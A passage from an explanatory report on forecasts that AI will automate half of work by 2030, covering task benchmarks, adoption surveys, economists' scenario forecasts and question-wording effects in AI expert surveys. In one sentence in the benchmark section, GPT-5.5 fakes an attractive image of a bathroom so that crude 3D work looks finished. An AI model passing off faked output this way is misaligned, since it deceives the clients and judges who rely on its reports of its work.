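Reliability is separate from quality. A 60 per cent success rate might mean that AI always succeeds at six tasks in ten and always fails at the other four, so an employer could hand over the six. Or it might mean that AI succeeds six times in ten at every task, so the employer would have to check the results of any task they handed over. The ratings look closer to the second case, at least across broad kinds of work, since success rates varied only from 49.8 per cent for legal tasks to 69 per cent for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

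Requiring a higher success rate rules out many tasks. Mertens and colleagues estimate that by the middle of 2024 the best models succeeded 60 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Even the best models of late 2025 reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

Researchers can give partial credit instead of setting a bar. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic weighted tasks by success rate and importance to calculate how much of each occupation its Claude models can perform. If AI succeeded 60 per cent of the time at the tasks it "can do" in the imaginary economy, this approach would reduce its share of hours from 38 to about 23 per cent. That figure may still be too high where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

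Cost matters most for physical work. Robots can perform tasks that fill 34 per cent of US working hours, but Anthropic found that they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. A robot can weld, for example, but 최 reports that automating the rest of a welder's job, such as moving large parts and climbing ladders, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. If robot prices keep falling by about 3 per cent a year, the cost-competitive share will take around 40 years to reach 10 per cent. An immediate 20 per cent price cut would raise the share to only about 0.8 per cent of working hours.

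### Tests built from paid work

Some researchers test AI on complete pieces of professional work. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task is to prepare a price quotation for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. Expert judges compare AI's result with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie.

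*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the best model on GDPval, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, had won 60 per cent of its comparisons with professionals' work and tied another 14 per cent. The headline figure usually adds the two, giving 74 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of the test, has since tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on GDPval tasks. But that version ranks models against one another, as Brand and Burnham explain, so it can't show how often they match a professional.

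The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower figure. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Judges decide whether AI's work is at least as good as what the original freelancer delivered. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, nearly twice the score of the next best model. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise to July 2026 and gives 16.1 per cent.)

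The length of the work probably explains little of the gap between 74 and 15.8 per cent. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and the freelance projects 29. Length could matter in principle, because a long project fails if any important part of it is bad. If a project had ten parts and AI had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would complete only 11 per cent of projects. But the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and Mertens and colleagues found that it fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took ten times as long.

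The kind of work is probably the better explanation. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that usually produce documents or spreadsheets. The freelance projects are mostly multimedia work, such as animations, 3D models and floor plans, because the index uses projects that judges can evaluate by looking or listening. Current models are weaker at multimedia work, which also requires them to operate design software. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs were poorly made.

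Judging the results is difficult as well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it to match human verdicts on earlier models. It gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent from human judges. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the actual 3D model to notice that it was crude.

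Neither headline score takes cost into account. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 a project, so at a 15.8 per cent pass rate each acceptable result cost at most about $950. Clients had paid an average of $600 for the original work. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished without reaching the limit, but a client would also need time to find the one good result in six.

### Could any of these settle the forecast?

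These measurements differ in both the total and the bar:

| Source | Work included | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All US working hours | A robot can perform the task, often only in limited settings | 34% |
| Anthropic | US job tasks | A robot is cost-competitive | 0.3% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Text-based tasks that AI could speed up | Usable without edits | 60% |
| Mertens and colleagues | The same tasks | Better than an average worker | 27% |
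| Patwardhan and colleagues' GDPval | Digital tasks in 44 occupations | At least as good as a professional's result | 74% (February 2026) |
| Center for AI Safety | 240 freelance projects | At least as good as the freelancer's result | 15.8% |

The two benchmarks can't settle a forecast about half of all work. Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would show only that AI can do the kinds of projects in its sample. Brand and Burnham also point out that tasks in both benchmarks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, while people in ordinary jobs have to find out what is wanted and work with others. They expect that if AI scores highly, professionals will delegate more and spend more time checking its work, but AI won't take over their occupations.

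Mertens and colleagues come closer, because they cover far more occupations and extend their results to 2030. They estimate that, if progress continues at its recent pace, the best models will meet the lowest of three quality levels 88 to 97 per cent of the time on most of the tasks studied. For work better than an average worker's, the range is 78 to 91 per cent. These ranges cover tasks of different lengths and are not margins of error. They also aren't shares of all work, because the researchers first removed tasks that seemed unsuitable for AI.

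The researchers' first filter kept 62.6 per cent of O\*NET tasks. Multiplying this by 88 to 97 per cent gives a rough estimate of 55 to 61 per cent of all distinct tasks, or just over half. But many of those tasks are only partly text-based, so AI could write a perfect answer and still leave most of the task undone. The examples included all the information AI needed and asked for no more than 700 words. The share of distinct tasks may also be far from the share of hours.

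The researchers call their projection an upper bound, mainly because they doubt developers can keep increasing computing power as quickly as before. The freelance results show no slowdown yet, as the best score rose sixfold in the nine months after October 2025. The limits on what the study counts as work are a stronger reason for caution than the assumed pace of progress.

A fair test of the example forecast would need a fixed list of today's tasks, including physical ones, weighted by the time people spend on them and the number of people in each occupation. Workers would then need to grade AI's attempts in 2030 against a quality level, success rate and price chosen in advance. Most parts of this test exist, but nobody has yet combined them.

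The choice of measure alone can determine the answer. Anthropic estimates that about 80 per cent of job tasks, weighted by working time, are already exposed to either robots or language models. If exposure counted as automation, AI would have passed one half before the end of 2026, and a forecast giving it a 30 per cent chance of doing so by 2030 would make no sense. If physical tasks counted only when robots were as cheap as workers, they would add almost nothing to the total at today's prices, and other AI systems would need to do more than nine tenths of all other work to reach one half.

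## Does "automating" mean that AI could do the work or that it does?

Somebody who expects AI to automate the checking of insurance claims could mean any of four things:

- AI can check a claim correctly in a test.
- AI can do it reliably and cheaply enough to compete with a clerk.
- Insurers use AI to check claims.
- Insurers no longer employ the clerks who used to check them.

The probability that AI could do work by a given year can be much higher than the probability that it does. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that AI will be able to do half of all work in tests by the end of 2030. If it can, she gives a 60 per cent chance that it will also be reliable and cheap enough to compete with people. If it is, she gives a 40 per cent chance that employers will have handed half of all work over to it, and if they have, a 30 per cent chance that the people who did that work will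 have lost their jobs. Multiplying these together gives a 48 per cent chance that AI will be able to compete with people, a 19 per cent chance that employers will have handed the work over and a 6 per cent chance that the people who did it will have lost their jobs.

(The multiplication assumes that each step requires the one before. This is only roughly true, since people already use AI for tasks it often gets wrong.)

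Long-running expert surveys on high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour ask about competitive ability, whether or not anyone uses it.

### How much work AI does now

People use AI for much less work than it could do, and the size of the gap depends on how researchers measure use. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports results from a quarterly survey of US adults. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 per cent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. But AI assisted only 6.3 per cent of work hours, and workers estimated that it saved them 2.2 per cent of their work hours. Of these three figures, the time saved is probably closest to the share of work that AI has taken over.

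Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll from the same quarter in which 52 per cent of workers used AI in their jobs but only 15 per cent used it daily. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys from around the end of 2025. In these surveys, about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work, and an estimated 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it.

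The most detailed evidence comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to the O\*NET database, and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. For two fifths of tasks, more than 20 per cent of the people who did the task used AI for it, and the share was not above 70 per cent for any task.

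AI's ability alone doesn't easily explain this. If use depended only on whether AI could do a task, nearly everyone who did the task would use AI for it, or almost no one would. Bick and colleagues also found that "exposure scores", which predict where AI could affect work, explained between 7 and 44 per cent of the variation in use across tasks, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, possibly because of privacy rules or limited technical skills, while people with a lot of freedom in how they work used it more.

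### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected separate forecasts of AI's progress and of its economic effects from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, so those who took part may be unusual, although weighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference.

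Respondents read three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, so success in tests alone was not enough.

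On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 per cent chance, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14.0 per cent. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, giving slow progress 45 per cent and rapid progress 12.6 per cent. The public gave rapid progress 18.1 per cent, more than any other group did.

Respondents then forecast the economy twice over: once taking everything they believed into account, and again assuming that each scenario had come true. These are the economists' median forecasts:

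| | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

The last row shows the gap between ability and use most clearly. Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expects it to assist less than a quarter of work hours that year. Timing explains some of this gap, because AI might reach these abilities only shortly before the forecast date. But the median forecast for 2050, twenty years later, is still only 62 per cent.

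The figure could also be low even if AI replaced many workers, because when AI takes over a job entirely, the hours of that job drop out of the total. But the economists don't seem to have had this in mind, because they expected unemployment of only 6 per cent in 2030 under rapid progress, compared with 5 per cent in their overall forecast. Combined with their labour-force forecasts, these rates imply that about 56 adults in 100 would have a job under rapid progress, compared with about 58 overall.

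By 2050 the difference is larger. Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would remove around 10 million people from the US labour force. They took the difference between the labour force participation rates forecast for rapid progress (55.0 per cent) and slow progress (59.2 per cent) and applied it to about 270 million adults. With rapid progress, AI experts expected economic growth of 5.3 per cent a year by 2050, which is more than economists expected but far below the 30 per cent that some writers on AI have discussed.

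One reason to doubt these forecasts is that the survey showed historical data prominently beside the questions. The researchers accept that this may have moved answers closer to past trends.

### What the experts disagree about

Experts who forecast different rates of growth might disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what capable AI will do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress, but Karger and colleagues found that they disagree mainly about its economic effects once it is capable.

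An example from their paper shows what Cunningham's view would look like. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance, and expects growth of 8 per cent with it and 2 per cent without it. Another gives it a 10 per cent chance, and expects 6 per cent with it and 2.4 per cent without it. Their overall forecasts are

$$0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 2 = 4.4$$

$$0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times 2.4 = 2.76$$

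If the second forecaster also gave rapid progress a 40 per cent chance, her forecast would rise to 3.84 per cent. That would close about two thirds of the gap, so the two forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress.

The real economists were more like a different pair, whose numbers are close to the upper and lower quartiles of the economists' answers. An optimist gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and expects growth of 4.5 per cent with it and 3 per cent without it, or 3.3 per cent overall. A sceptic gives it a 7 per cent chance and expects 2.9 and 2 per cent, or about 2.1 per cent overall. If the sceptic adopted the optimist's 20 per cent, her forecast would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, closing a tenth of the gap, so nearly all of their disagreement is about how fast the economy would grow in either case.

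Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to make this comparison for all the economists at once. They combined every economist's range of possible growth rates into one distribution, then calculated how much of its variance, a measure of spread, came from each source. For growth up to 2030, about 84 per cent came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16 per cent from disagreement about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

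Economists disagree about AI's progress, despite that 0.3 per cent figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Their disagreement adds little to the variance because they expect rapid progress to make little difference to growth. If we use the average scenario probabilities and the median forecast for each scenario, even someone who gave rapid progress a 50 per cent chance would forecast growth of only 2.8 per cent.

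A later survey gives this some support. LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, twice the figure in the original survey. The median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5 per cent in both surveys.

The method has a weakness, though, because the researchers had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios for the calculation. A disagreement about which of those two is coming therefore counts as a disagreement about the economy. This probably doesn't overturn the result. The median growth forecasts were 2.0 per cent for slow progress and 2.6 per cent for moderate progress. Even if half of the economists had been certain of slow progress and the other half of moderate progress, that difference would account for only about a third of the disagreement within the combined scenario. Respondents may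 also have pictured different AI abilities when they read the same description. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect.

### Forecasts of use and of replacement

The LEAP forecast, which Murphy and colleagues published in November 2025, is about how much AI will be used. It predicts that AI will assist 18 per cent of US work hours in 2030. Economists gave Karger and colleagues a much lower forecast of 10.1 per cent for the same quantity at around the same time, but most of LEAP's experts are not economists.

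Recent data fall between the two forecasts. According to the FRED Blog, the share of hours rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent in roughly seven quarters. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will reach about 11 per cent by mid-2030. If it keeps growing by about 28 per cent a year, as it has recently, it will reach about 17 per cent. LEAP's forecast requires growth to continue at about its recent percentage rate, while the economists' forecast requires it to slow.

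Metaculus has forecasts of both AI use and the replacement of workers. On 5 December 2026, its forecasters expected about 52 per cent of US workers to use AI daily in 2030. They also expected total US employment that year to be only 0.9 per cent lower than in 2025, with the middle half of their forecast ranging from a 6.2 per cent fall to a 3.2 per cent rise. Their median forecast for 2035 was a fall of 2.2 per cent.

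AI would account for only part of a fall in employment, so Metaculus also asks what will happen if AI stops improving on benchmarks. In that case, forecasters expect employment to be 0.9 per cent higher in 2030 and 0.7 per cent higher in 2035. The difference suggests that further AI progress lowers the employment forecast by about 1.8 points for 2030 and 2.9 for 2035. These estimates are approximate because the two questions didn't have exactly the same forecasters.

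Total employment can hide replacement if people who lose their jobs to AI find others. A more direct question came out of Threshold 2030, a conference on AI and the economy held in Boston in October 2024 (*Conference Report Threshold 2030*). Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024) asks about AI doing workers' jobs "end-to-end" in 2030. In July 2025, the median forecast was 14.1 per cent, with an interquartile range of 6.2 to 27.6 per cent. An earlier version of the question closed with an estimate of 9.75 per cent.

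These are much weaker evidence than the employment forecasts, since only 22 and 15 people answered. Still, they differ greatly from the estimate of use. In another question from the conference, Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), the estimate was that 84 per cent of remote workers will give AI such tasks at least three times a week in 2030. Remote workers are especially likely to use AI, so the figures for all workers would be closer together.

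These forecasts make it possible to compare readings of "a 30 per cent chance of automating half of economically valuable work by 2030". If "automating" means that AI could do the work competitively, automating half of work probably falls between Karger and colleagues' moderate and rapid scenarios. Economists gave a 61 per cent chance to at least moderate progress and 14 per cent to rapid progress, so a forecast of 30 per cent, which is between the two, is unremarkable.

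If "automating" means that AI does the work, 30 per cent is high, because LEAP's median answers imply at most a 25 per cent chance that AI will even assist with half of work hours.

If it means replacement, 30 per cent is extreme. In June 2026 Metaculus showed a 1 per cent chance of US employment falling below 30 per cent by 2030. Assuming this refers to the share of adults with jobs, it would be about half the present level. (AI could replace half of workers without halving employment if most of them found new work, but they would have to find it very quickly.)

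### How quickly ability turns into use

Karger and colleagues report that economists who expected a long delay mostly argued from history, citing electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to make economies measurably more productive. These economists also expected progress to be uneven, because work that still needs people would hold back the rest, and because data centres and power plants take years to build.

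The history of electric motors is a weaker guide to office work than to physical work. Factories had to replace their machinery to benefit from electric motors, while office workers can use a language model on the computers they already have. Companies still need time to reorganise, decide who is responsible for mistakes and work out which tasks to hand over. Robots, by contrast, have to be built and installed.

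A forecaster whom Metaculus quotes gives a more recent example. The number of photographic process workers in the US took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made their technology nearly obsolete. The forecaster expects many jobs to include a long list of small tasks that AI takes time to learn. Another cites the "O-ring" idea, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Under this idea, if one bad step can ruin a product, a job with even one step that AI can't do still needs a person. Cheaper work can also increase demand. If AI halves the time a translation takes and customers order twice as many, an agency needs as many translators as before.

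Employment can also fall quickly, as it did for photographic workers. Their employment halved in five years, whereas Metaculus forecasts a fall of less than 1 per cent for all jobs by 2030. But even if jobs started disappearing at the photographic workers' rate in December 2026, half would not be gone until the end of 2031.

Those who expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies also have some evidence. The same Metaculus forecaster notes that each new technology tends to spread faster than the last, as mobile phones did compared with landlines. New companies can build their work around AI from the start, so its spread doesn't depend entirely on old companies changing, although new companies would still need several years to displace old ones. Adoption is also rising quickly. Semafor reports that the share of employees whose organisation had adopted AI rose from 41 to 47 per cent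 in one quarter of 2026.

People may also use AI for more of their work even if AI doesn't improve. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied AI to more tasks, and that people whose jobs included tasks well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. A possible explanation is that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort that makes each further use easier. If so, today's low figures partly reflect how new the tools are.

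The case for slow change is stronger for 2030 than for later dates. For AI to assist half of work by mid-2030, assisted hours would have to grow by about 68 per cent a year, well over twice the recent rate. Most assisted work also still needs a person. One Metaculus forecaster expects O-ring jobs and new kinds of work to limit losses until 2030, but expects AI to have improved so much by 2035 that they no longer can.

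## How much does the wording of the question change the experts' answer?

In an October 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every human task by 2047. They gave an even chance for every human occupation only by 2116, though the two questions describe nearly the same event.

The research group AI Impacts has run this survey four times since 2016, with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. The 2,778 respondents had all published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, from two of those conferences.

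Each researcher saw a random subset of the questions, in randomly assigned wordings. This makes the survey a set of experiments as well as a poll. If two groups get different wordings and their answers differ by more than sampling error, the wording must be responsible, because groups chosen at random are otherwise alike.

### All tasks or all occupations

Grace and colleagues collected 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another 774 about the full automation of labour (FAOL). Their definition of HLMI requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They call an occupation fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...", and FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations. For both questions, the researchers told respondents to ignore cases where being human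 is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

These are the dates by which each survey's combined forecast reached an even chance:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates for a 10 per cent chance are much closer together than the even-chance dates. In the 2023 survey they were 2027 for HLMI (down from 2029 in the 2022 survey) and 2037 for FAOL. The 2016 respondents put the 10 per cent date for FAOL earlier than 2037 but the even-chance date later than the 2023 respondents did, so the 2023 forecast for FAOL is less spread out.

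If we take the definitions literally, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. A lawyer's tasks, for example, include deciding what to do next and noticing when a case has changed, and HLMI covers those too. FAOL is even slightly easier to reach, since it requires only that suitable machines "could be built".

The gap of 69 years overstates the disagreement. The FAOL forecast takes 79 years to climb from 10 to 50 per cent, or about half a percentage point a year, so a small change in people's probabilities can move the date of a 50 per cent chance by many years. This is probably partly why that date moved from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. It is fairer to compare probabilities at a single date, though the difference is still very large for two descriptions of nearly the same thing. If we draw straight lines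 between the published points, the researchers gave HLMI about a 30 per cent chance by 2037 and FAOL 10 per cent. By 2047 the figures are 50 per cent and about 15 per cent.

#### What could explain the gap

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations, each with a prediction that a further experiment could check.

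Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. If so, adding the same instruction to the FAOL question should close the gap. But disruption would have to be remarkably likely to explain the whole gap. Respondents would lower a 30 per cent chance by 2037 to 10 per cent only if they thought disruption would prevent two thirds of the cases in which AI would otherwise have succeeded by then.

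The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing occupation that would be among the last to go. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate may make the automation of "all occupations" seem further away. If so, respondents would give earlier dates for FAOL if it were the opening question, and later dates for HLMI if they first had to name the hardest task they could think of.

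If this explanation is right, the later date may be the more carefully considered one. "All" includes the hardest case, which the people asked about FAOL had just thought about. Those asked about HLMI could have pictured an impressive machine without considering what it still couldn't do.

Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, they should give later dates when the HLMI question mentions plumbing or nursing. But another answer in the survey suggests that this can't explain much. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to wire a new home by 2040. That is only one physical task, but its date is earlier than the one for HLMI and far earlier than 2116.

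Finally, respondents may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction. Grace and colleagues mention this partly because of their experience testing the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. Respondents could easily have made this mistake, since "automation of labour" usually refers to something that has happened to workers. If they did, a reminder of the instruction just before the answer box should bring the date forward. The 2116 date would also be partly a forecast of when employers will use AI, which economists expect to come long after AI is able to do the work.

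Researchers in the same survey also estimated how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had taken place since they started working in it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is only weak evidence for the earlier HLMI date, because matching people in one area of AI is easier than matching them at everything.

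AI Impacts has also published a reanalysis that recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, though its author is only moderately confident that this is an improvement.

The example forecast is about "economically valuable work" and doesn't mention tasks or occupations, so an expert could picture either. The AI Impacts surveys compared the two words only in questions about automating all work, so the choice of word could have a smaller effect on a forecast about half of it. Still, anyone comparing two such forecasts should check which word each question used before looking for deeper disagreement.

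### Naming the year or naming the probability

There are two ways to ask an expert when something will happen. The expert answers a fixed-probability question with years ("In how many years will there be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI?") and a fixed-year question with probabilities ("How likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years?").

A perfectly consistent person would give equivalent answers whether asked for years or for probabilities. For example, a researcher might think HLMI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 8 years, 50 per cent within 25 and 90 per cent within 70. Asked for years, she answers 8, 25 and 70. Asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years, she might answer 14, 42 and 78 per cent. All six points lie on the same rising curve. If a large group of such people were split at random, with one half asked for years and the other for probabilities, the two halves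 should produce about the same curve.

Grace and colleagues tested this by giving each researcher one question format throughout the survey. In 2023, researchers who were given probabilities and asked to name years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2040, 17 years away. Those who were given years and asked to name probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. These fixed-year questions also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

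The 17-year gap between these dates is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. It is also larger than the biggest difference the preprint reports between groups of respondents, which was that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

It isn't clear why the format has such a strong effect. One possibility is that a fixed-probability question, such as when the chance of HLMI will reach 90 per cent, seems to presuppose that HLMI will arrive. Somebody who suspects that it might never arrive has no natural way to answer. A fixed-year question makes doubt easy to express, because a respondent can write a low number for every year. The choice of years may matter too, since a list that starts at 10 years suggests that little will happen before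 then.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. This is reasonable, but the 2047 date partly reflects that choice. With only one format, the headline date would have been 2040 or 2057.

The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the opposite, but it is weaker evidence about the format. Its fixed-year question asked for a share of tasks rather than a probability, so the format wasn't the only thing that changed.

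The example forecast names a year, so it looks like the answer to a fixed-year question. If the same effect applies, experts asked for the year in which the chance reaches 30 per cent might well choose one before 2030. The size of the effect over only four years is unknown.

#### Comparing surveys over time

The question's format changes the level of a forecast, but readers can still see whether experts have changed their minds by comparing answers to the same wording. Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probability answers from 2022 and 2023 and found that both the HLMI and FAOL dates had moved earlier by more than chance would explain. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

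Forecasts of narrower milestones moved much less. The survey also asked about tasks such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and 32 of these appeared in both years. Their even-chance dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Specific questions may produce steadier answers because they leave less room for interpretation. But most of these tasks had even-chance dates less than ten years away, so those dates couldn't have moved 13 years earlier.

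### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a question about human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It also surveyed members of the public, all college graduates and largely from the UK and the US, according to a post by Williams and the institute. It published the results in 2023.

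The public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when the question asked for a "1 in X" chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points out that the first answer is 750,000 times the second.

The "1 in X" version also gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the format and how much from the examples. Both could matter. A percentage box encourages people to answer in whole numbers, and 5 is a natural choice for "unlikely, but worth worrying about". An example of 1 in 300,000 suggests that a sensible answer has a lot of zeros.

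Neither median seems to reflect a settled belief. The median "1 in X" answer implies that the end of humanity is 50 times less likely than the death by lightning in the example, and probably few respondents had made that comparison and agreed with it.

This experiment is less worrying for a forecast of 30 per cent, or roughly 1 in 3, because people have everyday experience of chances that size and there is no long row of zeros to lose track of. It matters more for the unlikely outcomes in a compound forecast. An expert asked for the chance that AI will automate 90 per cent of work by 2030 might write "1 per cent" in one format and "1 in 5,000" in another. However, the experiment's respondents were not AI experts, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods said in October 2025 that, to its author's knowledge, the effect had been observed only once.

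### Scenarios as anchors

The lightning example may have acted as an anchor, which is a number or description in a question that pulls answers towards itself. Surveys of AI progress often contain less obvious anchors. LEAP asked its members about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030, similar to those Karger and colleagues used.

Bouchard objects that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can write a three-minute song as good as a record label's and plan and book a family holiday, and robots can load the dishwasher in some modern homes. No scenario describes AI that has almost stopped improving. A sceptic who sees this much progress in the slowest option might conclude that informed people expect at least that much, and raise their own forecast.

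Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that panellists had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" also covers anything slower. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy agreed that the published results should have included the words "best matching".

That reply addresses the logic of the question, since a sceptic can pick the closest match. But respondents still read the same three descriptions, which may anchor their answers. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one of near-stagnation, which would have been a simple improvement.

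It isn't clear whether the scenarios changed anyone's answer. As Bouchard accepts, nobody can measure a wording effect from one version of a question. That would take a second group given different scenarios, and Murphy said that LEAP was running tests of framing and that results would follow. Anchors can also push answers in the opposite direction, as the historical data shown beside Karger and colleagues' questions may have done.

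### Do these surveys manufacture large numbers?

Some AI researchers think the AI Impacts survey produces alarming results because of how its questions are worded. They mainly criticise its best-known finding, that half of the respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several of the survey's critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey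 asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey left out AI ethics conferences, and suspected that people who get less email or strongly want to be heard were more likely to respond. Others pointed to the survey's funding from groups that campaign on the dangers of AI.

AI Impacts has a good answer to the complaint that concerned researchers were more likely to respond. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and around 15 per cent took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. The most convincing evidence is that researchers who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human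 machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, which can't be the result of concerned people rushing to take part.

The sample may make the timelines too late, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI sooner and were less likely to respond. But Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the timelines too early.

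AI Impacts' reply is weaker on the wording. It points out that it asked about extinction-like outcomes in four different ways and got medians of 5 or 10 per cent each time. But all four questions asked for a percentage, so they couldn't show whether asking for percentages changes the answer. AI Impacts also argues that somebody who believed the chance was one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent, and that it's hard to see why they would write 5. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey, the median was 5 per cent in one format and almost zero in the other, so something like this does seem to happen, at least among people who aren't AI researchers. A better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. If 5 per cent were a careless way to write "almost impossible", they would probably have given lower ones.

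Dietterich's point about assumptions also applies to timelines. If fixed-probability questions produce earlier dates because they seem to assume that HLMI will arrive, then an unstated assumption halved the forecast time to an even chance of HLMI in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts deserves credit for making this visible, since a survey with only one wording would have had the same problem without revealing it. On its methods page, AI Impacts lists the inconsistency of experts' answers among the survey's most serious limitations and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

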